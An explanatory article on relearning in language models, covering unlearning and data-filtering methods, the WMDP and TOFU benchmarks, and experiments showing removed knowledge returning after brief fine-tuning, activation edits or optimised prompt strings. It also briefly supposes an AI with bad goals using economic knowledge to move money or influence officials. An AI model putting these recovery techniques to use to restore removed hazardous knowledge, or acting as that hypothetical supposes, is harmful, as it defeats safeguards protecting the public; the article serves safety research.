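# Relearning of unlearned or filtered knowledge in language models

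## How knowledge is removed from a language model

Relearning is the return of knowledge that developers have removed from a language model or tried to keep out of it. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text from the text before it, and it picks up many facts in the process. Developers don't want it to have some of this knowledge, such as private details about people or information that could help someone build a weapon. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows the chosen knowledge. Data filtering leaves the relevant text out of the training data so that the model never learns from it. After either one, the model does badly on questions about the subject. Researchers study relearning by training the model a little more, or adding text to its prompt, and then asking the questions again.

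### Weights, prompts and fine-tuning

A model can hold information in its weights or in its prompt. The weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. The prompt is the text the model is given when it is used, which may include documents and search results as well as the user's question. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) uses two tests to distinguish these sources. In a closed-book test, the model is given only the question, so a right answer has to come from the weights or from luck. In an open-book test, the prompt also includes a passage containing the answer.

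Most of the knowledge in a language model's weights comes from pretraining. This stage uses an enormous amount of general text, and each step adjusts the weights to make the actual next token, a word or part of a word, slightly more probable. O'Brien and colleagues used 550 billion tokens to pretrain models with 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on much less text.

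Full fine-tuning changes every weight in a model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank fine-tuning, which freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the model computes with $W_0 + BA$. If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. When $r$ is small, there are very few weights to train. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, an $r$ of one or two could be enough for matrices with 12,288 rows. In one set-up, the file of changes took up 35 megabytes, while a full copy of the model took up 350 gigabytes. Fine-tuning a large model this way needs much less hardware than full fine-tuning. It also preserves the original weights, which can be recovered exactly by subtracting $BA$.

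### What counts as forgotten

Every unlearning method discussed here needs a forget set, the material that the model should lose. Most also use a retain set, material on which the model should perform as well as before. The standard of success is the reference model, which developers train from scratch on everything except the forget set, so that it never learns the material. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) calls this the retrained model and uses "reference model" for the model before unlearning.

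Unlearning tries to reproduce the reference model's behaviour with far less computation, since building a reference model for every deletion request would be impractical. *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) reports that pretraining Meta's Llama-2-7b, the model used in the paper, took more than 184,000 GPU-hours, while the unlearning run took about one.

An ordinary test checks only a model's behaviour, so it cannot show whether knowledge has been removed from the weights or is still there but suppressed. A model that has lost a subject should relearn it at roughly the pace of the reference model, while one that suppresses it may need only a little training to recover it. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* that the methods they tested suppress knowledge rather than remove it.

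### The main unlearning methods

**Gradient ascent** is the oldest idea and the simplest. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the text $y$ after the text $x$. Ordinary training lowers the loss $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. Gradient ascent raises that loss on the forget set, which is the same as minimising

$$L_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

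Gradient ascent runs training backwards in the hope of undoing it. *Beyond Forgetting* (January 2026) still counts it among the most widely adopted methods, though its faults have been plain for years. Eldan and Russinovich give the example of a line in a Harry Potter book where Harry introduces himself with "My name is". Penalizing the model for predicting "Harry" there damages its grasp of the phrase "my name is" without removing what it knows about wizards. Most tokens in any forget set are likewise ordinary language that happens to appear in an unwanted text.

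The objective also has no lower bound, because a log-probability can fall forever. Zhang and colleagues show that the updates to the weights do not shrink once the model has lost an answer. In their experiments, the model's usefulness on other tasks soon dropped to zero and it wrote gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse. A common patch is gradient difference, which raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested it as one of the baselines in *TOFU*.

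**Negative preference optimisation** (NPO) is Zhang and colleagues' own repair. They adapted it from preference training, which shows a model a good response and a bad one, and they kept only the bad one. Let $\rho = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_0(y \mid x)$ be the probability of a forget-set answer now, relative to its probability in the original model. The loss is

$$L_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1 + \rho^{\beta}\right)\right],$$

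where $\beta$ is a positive constant. Differentiating gives the gradient-ascent step multiplied by $2\rho^\beta/(1+\rho^\beta)$. At the start $\rho$ is 1, the multiplier is 1, and NPO behaves just like gradient ascent. With $\beta = 1$, an answer that has sunk to a tenth of its old probability gets less than a fifth of the original push, and the push dies away as the answer does. Zhang and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that the drift towards collapse is exponentially slower than under gradient ascent.

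**Representation misdirection** (RMU) leaves the outputs alone and goes for the model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it. They pick a layer and draw one random direction $u$, which stays fixed from then on. With $h_\theta$ for the activations at that layer in the model under change and $h_0$ for those in a frozen copy of the original, the loss is

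$$L_{\text{RMU}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left\|h_\theta(x) - c\,u\right\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left\|h_\theta(x) - h_0(x)\right\|^2.$$

The first term pushes the activations for every forget-set token towards the same meaningless point $c\,u$, which leaves the later layers without useful information. The second keeps the activations for retain-set text where they were. The constant $c$ sets how far the target point is from zero, and $\alpha$ sets how much weight the retain set gets. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) contrasts RMU, which acts on hidden representations, with NPO, which acts in output space. *Forget What Comes Next* (November 2026) still lists RMU among the most widely used methods.

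Li and colleagues found that updating only the chosen layer and the two before it was enough. The rest of the network stays unchanged, so RMU seems more like suppression than removal. They argue that it is robust because neither linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's activations, nor adversarial prompts could recover the unlearned knowledge. But those tests did not change the weights, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their approach does not address relearning in models whose weights are public. They also found that unlearning worked better when the retain set was general Wikipedia text than when it was harmless text from the same field, because text close to the subject let the model relearn what it was losing.

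**Circuit breaking** comes from *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), which aimed to interrupt harmful answers by altering the representations that lead to them. Its retain term is much like RMU's, but it has no fixed target for the forget set. Training instead changes the activations on that set until they are orthogonal to those the original model produced for the same text. O'Brien and colleagues used circuit breaking to suppress knowledge, with low-rank adapters at six layers spread through the network. The original matrices stay frozen, so they still encode whatever biology they did before, and the adapters only add a correction to their output.

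### Filtering and removable modules

Document filtering removes unwanted material from the training data before the model is trained. O'Brien and colleagues checked every training document against a list of biological terms and sent any document containing at least two of them to a small classifier, which judged the whole text. The classifier used less than 1% as much compute as training. In a stricter version, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the list had flagged, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents. Apart from the filter's mistakes, the resulting model is a reference model, and it is much harder to retrain than an unlearned one.

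Token filtering acts on individual tokens rather than whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep a model from learning medicine while still letting it learn biology. One variant, loss masking, lets the model read medical tokens but not learn from predicting them. The other, removal, replaces those tokens with a placeholder, so the model does not read them either, but this leaves gaps in the surrounding sentences. The argument for filtering tokens is that models can learn from small fragments of text. The early language model GPT-2 learned some basic French from stray phrases in English documents, and a document filter would have to discard a lot of good English to catch them all. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering preserved more of the model's ability in biology than document filtering did.

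Removable modules are a third approach, best known through gradient routing. During pretraining, the developer sends the updates from labelled text into one designated part of the network, which can be deleted afterwards. According to Rathi and Radford, the model in principle learns to sort material that the labels missed, so imperfect labels do less harm than they do in filtering.

### Test sets and how to read a score

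Three test sets are common in this literature. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is Li and colleagues' set of 3,668 four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover precursors to dangerous knowledge and topics close to it, but not the dangerous knowledge itself. Li and colleagues held back 122 biology questions because they were too sensitive to publish. Models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, which is decent evidence that the public questions are a good proxy for dangerous knowledge. The forget set for biology is a collection of research papers, so the model never trains on the questions. The usual retain set is still Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026).

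For TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors with 20 questions and answers each, fine-tuned models on all of them, and then set the task of forgetting 2, 10 or 20 authors. Because no pretraining data mentions these authors, a reference model is easy to make by fine-tuning a fresh copy on only the authors to be kept. Maini and colleagues then test statistically whether the unlearned model and the reference model can be told apart by how they rate true answers against false ones. None of their baseline methods did well. NPO later became the first method with reasonable results when the forget set was half of the authors, where earlier methods had struggled with a tenth. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for the field. TOFU is a weaker test of removing what a model knows about the world, because its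 models learned about the authors through brief fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

Who's Harry Potter, by contrast, tries to remove knowledge that is all over the internet, both in the books themselves and in discussion of them. Eldan and Russinovich estimated what a model not trained on the books would predict for each token in them, then fine-tuned on those generic predictions instead of using gradient ascent. On 300 prompts that invite the model to continue a Potter-like passage, a score for familiarity with the books fell from 0.290 to 0.007. Some knowledge still leaked, and the model would include Hogwarts when asked for a list of fictional schools. Eldan and Russinovich also doubted that the method would carry over to non-fiction, which has fewer distinctive names and deals more in ideas, as economics writing does.

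Multiple-choice tests usually take the model's answer to be whichever letter from A to D it assigns the highest probability, so blind guessing scores 25%. When Li and colleagues applied RMU to Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, its accuracy on the biology questions fell by about half, from 63.7% to 31.2%. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) subtracts the 25 points expected from guessing on the same 1,273 questions. By that measure, Zephyr-7B's score fell from 38.7 to 6.2 points, a loss of about 84% of its accuracy above chance.

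The 25% expected from random guessing is too low a baseline for WMDP-Bio, the biology part, because O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. A model with no knowledge of biology could therefore comfortably beat the unlearned Zephyr by using patterns in how people write exams, and a rise from 30% to 40% after further training might reflect better exam technique. O'Brien and colleagues made two stricter versions of the test. One keeps the 868 questions that three other models could not guess from the options alone. The other is a cloze test of 1,076 questions, which never shows the options side by side and scores each answer separately by the probability the model assigns to it, corrected for length.

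### Ignorance of economies and institutions

Li and colleagues use unlearning because a model cannot reveal knowledge it lacks, even to a user who has bypassed its safeguards. The same reasoning applies to economic and institutional knowledge (of markets, firms, laws, governments and organisations, and how to act through them). A developer might want a domain-restricted system that is excellent at materials science but knows little about people and society. A thief who stole it, or the system itself if its goals turned out badly, would then have less knowledge to use in moving money or influencing officials. There is also a wider argument for building AI without models of humans at all. But a materials laboratory has suppliers, budgets and safety regulations, and its staff will want to fine-tune the system on their own records and give it their own documents to read. The system may not stay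 ignorant after this further training or reading.

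## Recovery from fine-tuning on a fraction of the removed facts

A suppressed fact should come back quickly under fine-tuning, but fine-tuning a model on the removed facts also teaches it those facts. If the right answers return after 50 steps, a model that never knew the facts might have learned them in 50 steps too.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid this problem by training on some of the removed facts and testing on others. They split the forget set at random into two parts, T and V, and unlearn both. They then fine-tune the model on T and measure its accuracy on V. The facts must be independent, so that nobody could work out a fact in V from those in T. Knowing that Pac-Man came out in 1980, for example, doesn't help with the year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain. If accuracy on V rises anyway, the knowledge was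 still in the weights. Training on T can bring it out because unlearning suppressed both parts in the same way, so undoing the suppression for T may also undo it for V.

The test rests on a strict definition of removal. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question that is practically impossible to guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let $\theta$ be the trained weights and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. The method has removed the answer if and only if

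$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the true year had been 1949, the unlearned weights would not differ in any predictable way. Deeb and Roger use accuracy on V as a rough estimate of this quantity. High accuracy means that the weights still contain information about the answers, while accuracy near chance only suggests that they don't.

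### Facts from pretraining and facts from fine-tuning

Deeb and Roger worked mainly with Llama 3, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, and used four sets of questions. Three of them cover things the model learned in pretraining. Years covers the dates of major 20th-century events and is the closest of the four to institutional knowledge. The second set comes from MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional subjects, and they sorted its questions into ten groups with little overlap. WMDP-Deduped contains the 785 questions left from the 3,260 in WMDP's biology and cybersecurity parts after they removed near-duplicates and questions that test a skill. The fourth set, Random Birthdays, pairs made-up names with random birth years, so they first had to teach it to the model by fine-tuning. T had 628 questions and V had 157.

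The researchers tested gradient difference, RMU and a third method that fine-tunes the model on false statements made from the wrong answer options. In the main comparison, they let the model lose at most 5% of its accuracy on the retain set under each method. Unlearning used plain sentences, while retraining and testing used four-choice questions. For retraining, they tried six learning rates with up to six passes over T and kept the best result.

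On all three sets of pretraining facts, retraining brought every unlearned model's accuracy on V to at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same retraining. Retraining still recovered most of the dates when Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU on Years until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, so the methods' failure to remove the facts was not due to protecting the retain set. RepNoise, a method designed to resist fine-tuning, also failed once they searched widely enough for a good learning rate.

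The results for birthdays were different. The model again recovered most of them after RMU, but after the other two methods its accuracy returned to less than 35% of the original. Guessing alone would give at least 25%, so it recovered very little. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes, which unlearning can easily reverse. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) similarly distinguishes undoing the effect of particular training examples, which may take only a small change to the weights, from removing a concept spread across the model. If this is right, tests like TOFU overstate how durable unlearning is for real-world knowledge.

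That conclusion depends on a single dataset, and an earlier version of the dataset gave the opposite result. In that version, a few names appeared twice with different birthdays, and retraining did recover the birthdays. Deeb and Roger found the mistake after a reviewer asked about repeated names.

They also built a harder case, where they could be sure the facts were still in the weights. They fine-tuned only the first half of the model's layers on the birthdays until the model reached 98% accuracy, then froze those layers and applied unlearning only to the second half. The retain set contained other people's birthdays, so the model could not just stop answering questions about birthdays. Accuracy fell to 35% on the forget set and stayed at 82% on the retain set. Retraining on T quickly raised accuracy on the forget set to 83%.

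A low score on V is weaker evidence that the facts were removed than a high score is that they remain. If a method suppressed each fact in a different part of the model, training on T might leave V suppressed. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their test would not detect this.

### Calculating the recovery rate

The recovery rate is the share of the accuracy lost through removal that comes back. If a model's accuracy is $A_0$ before unlearning, $A_1$ after it and $A_2$ after fine-tuning, the rate is

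$$R = \frac{A_2 - A_1}{A_0 - A_1}.$$

If a model scores 70% before unlearning, 30% after it and 64% after fine-tuning, it has lost 40 points and regained 34, so its recovery rate is 85%. The ratio of its final accuracy to its original accuracy is 64/70, or 91%.

Papers also use "recovery rate" for other quantities. Deeb and Roger use it for a ratio whose denominator is the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. If that fine-tuning had raised the original model's accuracy from 70% to 72%, their recovery rate for the invented model would be 89%. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) uses their test but subtracts accuracy before retraining from accuracy after it, which gives 34 points.

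Dividing a model's accuracy after fine-tuning by the original model's accuracy makes recovery look larger, because the ratio includes right answers that the model never lost, including lucky guesses. If the original model scored 70% on four-choice questions, a model that only guessed would have a ratio of 25/70, or 36%. Deeb and Roger's 88% therefore slightly overstates recovery. With the same original score and an unlearned model that started at 30%, a ratio of 88% would mean a final accuracy of 61.6% and a recovery rate of 79%.

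### Recovery from a handful of examples

Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the model on hundreds of questions. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, got similar results with five or ten examples. They applied low-rank fine-tuning to unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B, which scored 64.4% on WMDP-Bio before unlearning. Besides RMU and NPO, they tested DPO, a kind of preference training, used here to make the model refuse questions on the subject. The recovery rates below are calculated from their accuracies.

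| Method | After unlearning or refusal training | After 5 forget-set examples | Recovery rate | After 10 retain-set examples | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 62.4% | 94% | 61.6% | 92% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 47.4% | 51% | 52.7% | 66% |
| DPO | 27.9% | 57.3% | 81% | 57.0% | 80% |

After unlearning with RMU, fine-tuning on five examples led the model to answer over 400 more questions correctly on a 1,273-question test. Five examples can't contain that many facts, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the model. RMU was also easier to undo than ordinary refusal training, although RMU is meant to remove the knowledge. NPO was harder to undo than RMU, but it reduced the model's general ability more.

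Łucki and colleagues reversed RMU without training. They compared the activations of the original and unlearned models, found the direction in which they differed at each layer, and subtracted it while the unlearned model was running. Accuracy rose to 64.7%, slightly above the original model's. This did not change the weights, so they must still have held what the model needed to answer.

Later work has mostly confirmed how little data is needed. *Beyond Forgetting* reports full recovery from a few samples that were from the forget set or relevant to it. Ataee and Triantafillou cite 2026 work in which a single fine-tuning step was enough. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) also reports recovery from text without the answers, as Łucki and colleagues found in their retain-set runs, but *Beyond Forgetting* found no recovery from irrelevant samples.

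Some newer methods resist relearning much better. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated the T and V test on Llama 3.1 8B with 80% of the facts in T. The table compares RMU with a combination of three techniques, including their own.

| Questions | Method | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After retraining on T | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
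| Years | RMU | 68.4% | 33.0% | 64.3% | 88% |
| Years | Combination | 68.4% | 25.9% | 30.9% | 12% |
| WMDP-Bio | RMU | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% | 62% |
| WMDP-Bio | Combination | 64.0% | 22.8% | 26.4% | 9% |
| WMDP-Cyber | RMU | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% | 90% |
| WMDP-Cyber | Combination | 57.6% | 25.9% | 31.6% | 18% |

The combination also did little harm elsewhere. After unlearning biology, the model scored 64.5% on MMLU, compared with 65.1% for the original and 45.5% for RMU. This is an advance on the methods of 2024, but the evidence for removal is weaker than it looks. Xiao and colleagues target activation patterns specific to individual facts, which might produce the fact-by-fact suppression that Deeb and Roger's test can miss.

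### Does the fine-tuning teach the answers?

In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that tests of this kind can add the knowledge they are supposed to detect. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors and gave them to Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed. Fine-tuning on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions significantly raised its accuracy on the others. Phi-1.5 had no suppressed knowledge of these authors, so it must have picked up patterns that the questions share. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) similarly reports that a TOFU reference model still answered many questions about the forget-set authors correctly, including some that seem hard to infer.

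Feng and colleagues extend the objection to prompts. Łucki and colleagues had used a search to find a 100-token string that raised RMU's accuracy to 53.9% when placed before each question. Feng and colleagues estimate that such a string can carry about 1,500 bits, and that about 1,430 bits would be enough to encode the answers to 55% of the test. In principle, the string itself could have supplied the answers. The estimate doesn't prove that it did, but it makes the result hard to interpret.

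Experimenters can correct for ordinary learning by giving a reference model the same fine-tuning as the unlearned model and comparing the gains. Suppose that in the earlier example the reference model rises from 30% to 40%. Ordinary learning could then explain 10 points of the unlearned model's 34-point gain. The corrected recovery rate is the other 24 points divided by the original 40-point loss, or 60% instead of 85%.

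Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, make this correction by subtraction. They fine-tune TOFU models on some of the forgotten authors, test them on others, and count how many answers revive. The reference model's revival rate, subtracted from the unlearned model's, leaves what they call excess revival. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, divide instead:

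$$r = \frac{\text{gain of the reference model}}{\text{gain of the unlearned model}}.$$

They cap the result at 1, a score that means the unlearned model gained no more than the reference model did. The invented example gives 10/34, or 0.29. Dorna and colleagues retrain on the forget set itself, so both models are learning the answers and the comparison is essential. The score was 0.48 when measured by how much a model's wording overlaps with the correct answer, and many unlearned models regained the material faster than the reference model. Scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.98 across their 12 measures, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the measure. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) applies the same comparison to models that handle images as well as text.

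A reference model may never have seen the names in the questions, so comparing against it does not control for familiarity with those names. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026) separates knowledge of a fact from familiarity with its parts. One copy of a small model learned invented facts, while another saw the same names and answers without the link between them. Both then trained on about 3,000 new facts, which made the first copy partly forget the old ones. It still relearned them faster than the second copy did, and needed about 18% fewer updates than for facts it had never seen. Zhou studied ordinary forgetting, so the figure is little guide to how much knowledge remains after unlearning. But the result supports the basic assumption that having learned a particular fact can make it faster to relearn.

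Splitting the facts into T and V addresses part of Feng and colleagues' objection. Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never seen the birthdays, and its best accuracy on V was 31.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Training on T therefore taught it almost nothing about V, so new learning can't explain the 83% in their harder case. They had no such control for the pretraining facts, because the model already knew them, so the independence of T and V there depends on how carefully they chose the questions.

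Xiao and colleagues' results provide an indirect check on whether training on T teaches the facts in V or a test-taking trick. If it did either, their combination should have improved after retraining on T, but it scored only 26.4% on the biology questions in V, even though the model otherwise worked well. However, the unlearning may have made biology harder to learn as well as harder to recall.

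Splitting the facts into retraining and test sets doesn't control for the answer format. Feng and colleagues scored the same models by answer letter and by the average probability of each answer's full text. Fine-tuning restored the original accuracy on letters but not on full text, particularly for NPO. Relearning also tended to take fewer examples when they had the same format as the unlearning data. Deeb and Roger retrained and tested with lettered options, so some of the recovery they measured could come from practice at choosing letters. Such practice can't fully explain the recovery on Years, because it doesn't help a model choose between dates, such as 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978 for Juan Carlos's accession. Choosing the right year doesn't establish that the model would also state it in its own words, and Feng and colleagues recommend reporting results across several formats for this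 reason.

The split also works only for knowledge that comes in separate pieces. Deeb and Roger give coding as an example of a skill that would be hard to divide into independent halves. Much economic knowledge is also hard to divide, because someone who relearns how central banks set interest rates can infer much about bond prices. A test on such material would need a reference model to show how much of the recovery came from inference.

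## Recovery from related or unrelated text

When a laboratory fine-tunes a model on its own records, the model can regain some of the knowledge it had unlearned, even if the laboratory is not trying to restore that knowledge and the records contain none of it. Researchers use the term "benign relearning" for relearning from text that does not contain the answers to the test questions. This may be a bigger worry than a deliberate attack for a system whose owner keeps updating it on ordinary material, because checking the new text for forbidden facts would reveal nothing to remove.

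### Recovery when the text lacks the answers

Hu and colleagues first tested recovery from related text on TOFU's invented authors. They took a version of the small model Phi-1.5 that knew the authors and used gradient ascent to unlearn ten of them. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers that mentioned only one book by each author, and asked for the author's other books. For one author, who had written *Promise by the Seine* and *Le Petit Sultan*, the unlearned model gave the second title as "Tensor Law". After 30 steps of this fine-tuning, which mentioned only the first book, it gave the right title again.

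The control was an ordinary Phi-1.5 that had never been trained on text about the books' authors. After fine-tuning on the same text, it never produced a missing title. The unlearned model succeeded 40% of the time after 30 steps. By 60 steps its success rate had dropped to 20%, because it had started to imitate the fine-tuning text, offering "Promise by the River Algiers" as a second book. Near misses such as "The Whispering Heart" for *The Whisper of Hearts* counted as failures. With lighter unlearning, the success rate passed 70%.

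In the next test, Hu and colleagues applied Eldan and Russinovich's unlearning method to a Llama-2 model with extra training on the Harry Potter novels, then fine-tuned it on one of the books with every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" removed. One question asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves. The model's answer was "Emily" after unlearning, "Hermione Granger" after 400 steps of fine-tuning, and "Dolores Umbridge" after 1,600. Success again passed 70% after light unlearning, but this is weaker evidence than the TOFU result because all ten test questions had the same answer, so a model that recovered one name and repeated it would score 100%. The test also had no control, and a good one seems hard to design because an ordinary Llama-2 can already identify Hermione.

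Hu and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning could recover exact wording. They made Llama-2 memorise eight paragraphs of *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*, made it unlearn them, and then fine-tuned it on general facts about Harry, Ron and Hermione written by GPT-4. The facts included birthdays and wands but no text from the paragraphs. Afterwards the model could complete some of the passages word for word. They scored the completions with ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. An ordinary Llama-2 scored 0.145 before fine-tuning on the same facts and 0.141 after, so the facts alone did not help it complete the passages.

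The last test most closely resembles what might happen to a deployed system. Hu and colleagues picked 15 WMDP questions, had GPT-4 write general background on their subjects from public articles, many of them medical, and ran a second pass to remove any answers. They tested the models on 70 questions without showing the answer options, and GPT-4 rated each reply from 1 to 10. Zephyr-7B averaged 5.92 before unlearning. Low-rank unlearning with NPO lowered the average to 1, and fine-tuning on the background text raised it to 5.08.

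This result has no control, because Hu and colleagues had no model ignorant of biology to fine-tune on the same articles. The unlearned models had also been producing gibberish, so some of the rise in ratings must come from their writing sentences again. Measured recovery also depends heavily on the test. After relearning, an RMU model had regained 83% of its lost accuracy on multiple-choice questions but only 9% of its lost rating on written answers, most of which were still a single repeated token. Zeroing out the layer that RMU had corrupted before fine-tuning the model raised recovery on written answers to 73%, apparently because the damaged layer had been blocking knowledge that the rest of the network still held.

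Hu and colleagues think that this happens because unlearning makes each forgotten token less probable without removing the associations between tokens. To test this, they trained a Llama-2 model to memorise lists of first names in which "Mark" often followed "Anthony", then made it unlearn the lists until it never produced the pair. When they fine-tuned it on the same lists, cut off at "Anthony", it produced "Mark" again, although the name was nowhere in the fine-tuning text. After 17 steps, the model produced the pair every time if the original lists had contained seven repetitions of it, 23% of the time with three repetitions, and never with one. If real text works the same way, the easiest knowledge to recover would be whatever is repeated most often in the training data, such as the link between central banks and interest rates.

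### How closely related the text has to be

Hu and colleagues then varied the fine-tuning text. In the experiment with names, the model produced the unlearned pair of names 20% of the time after fine-tuning on lists of women's names, and 9% of the time after fine-tuning on gibberish. On WMDP's multiple-choice questions, a model unlearned with gradient ascent scored 24.7%. Fine-tuning it on relevant background text in English raised the score to 47.8%, similar text in German raised it to 43.8%, and gibberish left it at 25.1%.

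Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) turned this into a benchmark, BLUR, with fine-tuning texts at three levels of relevance. For Harry Potter, the most relevant text describes the characters, and the middle one covers wizards and magic in general. For WMDP, the most relevant is the background text from the earlier experiment, and the middle one is college biology. For a set of questions about 200 famous people, the most relevant text covers films and celebrities, and the middle one covers popular car brands. The least relevant text is always 20 paragraphs of Lorem ipsum, a meaningless Latin filler. The scores below measure the overlap between a model's answers and those it gave before unlearning.

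| Forgotten subject | Unlearning method | Before relearning | Most relevant text | Middle text | Lorem ipsum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | Gradient ascent | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Harry Potter | NPO | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| WMDP | Gradient ascent | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| WMDP | NPO | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Famous people | Gradient ascent | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
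| Famous people | NPO | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.10 |

Hu, Kale and colleagues conclude that more relevant text restores more of the unlearned knowledge. The first four rows fit this well, although a little of the recovery from the most relevant Harry Potter text is ordinary learning, because that text gives Harry's birthday, which is one of the test questions. The rows on famous people fit badly, because text about cars restored answers about celebrities as well as text about celebrities did. This suggests that almost any sensible English prose would have worked for this subject.

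### Shared topic or shared sentence structure

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* disputes that topic is the main cause. BLUR's models made one pass over each text, so those given longer texts got more training steps. The researchers repeated the experiment with the same number of steps for every text and reported the best score reached during training. Most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared, and on Harry Potter even Lorem ipsum did about as well as the other texts. Using equal steps is clearly fairer, but reporting the best score is more debatable, because scores fluctuate during fine-tuning and picking the peak can hide real differences.

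Their own explanation is sentence structure. To test this, they unlearned ten TOFU authors from a Llama-2 model and asked it for each author's full name, given details such as place and date of birth. They compared two fine-tuning sets. The first asked other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born or what they wrote, so it kept the topic but changed the structure. The second asked for the full names of different authors, which kept the structure but changed the topic.

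They measured the similarity of two strings $s_1$ and $s_2$ by

$$\text{Sim}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)},$$

where $d$ is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one string into the other and $|s|$ is the length of a string. The set with the same structure had an average similarity of 0.45 to the test questions, and the set with the same topic 0.23.

In one comparison, training on the same-topic set recovered none of the missing names at any point in 47 steps, even though the set contains them. It says, for instance, that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. Training on the same-structure set recovered 20% of the names after 11 steps and 80% after 23. A reference model recovered no names from either set, so the models were not learning the answers from the sets.

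The same-topic questions give a name and ask for a fact, while the test gives facts and asks for a name. The same-structure questions run in the same direction as the test. This is a weakness in the design because the two sets differ both in wording and in what they train the model to retrieve, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences.

The researchers attribute the effect to repetition in the forget set. Nearly every answer in it starts with something like "The full name of the author is", and unlearning suppressed this opening more than the name after it. When the researchers supplied the opening themselves, the unlearned model gave the correct name about 90% of the time. By this explanation, fine-tuning on other authors' names would restore the opening, and the model would then complete it with the forgotten name.

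If this is right, the remedy is to make the forget set less repetitive. The researchers had GPT-4o rephrase each question in a different form before unlearning, which cut the average similarity between the forget set and the same-structure set from 0.45 to 0.22. After 50 steps of unlearning on the rewritten questions, fine-tuning on the same-structure set no longer recovered any names. Unlearning also took fewer steps and so did less damage. The model scored 0.31 instead of 0.16 on a combined measure of performance on the other TOFU authors. Paraphrases from a smaller open model, Llama-3-8B, worked nearly as well. But the fine-tuning set in this test still used the original wording. Fine-tuning on questions in many different forms might recover more after unlearning on the rewritten forget set, and real updates to a deployed system would come in many forms.

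Two further experiments used knowledge from pretraining. The first used ten Harry Potter questions to compare BLUR's text about the characters with trivia about other fictional worlds, such as "What is Frodo Baggins's birthday?" The Potter text had little effect, even though it at least partly answered five of the questions, while the trivia brought the model back to about its original score. In the second experiment, the model unlearned a biochemistry article. The researchers then replaced most of the scientific terms in sentences from the article with irrelevant words such as "kayaks" and "stalactites", and fine-tuned the model on the result. After about 24 steps, the model had recovered almost everything they tested, but they used only five questions, and the altered text still named the enzyme that the article was about.

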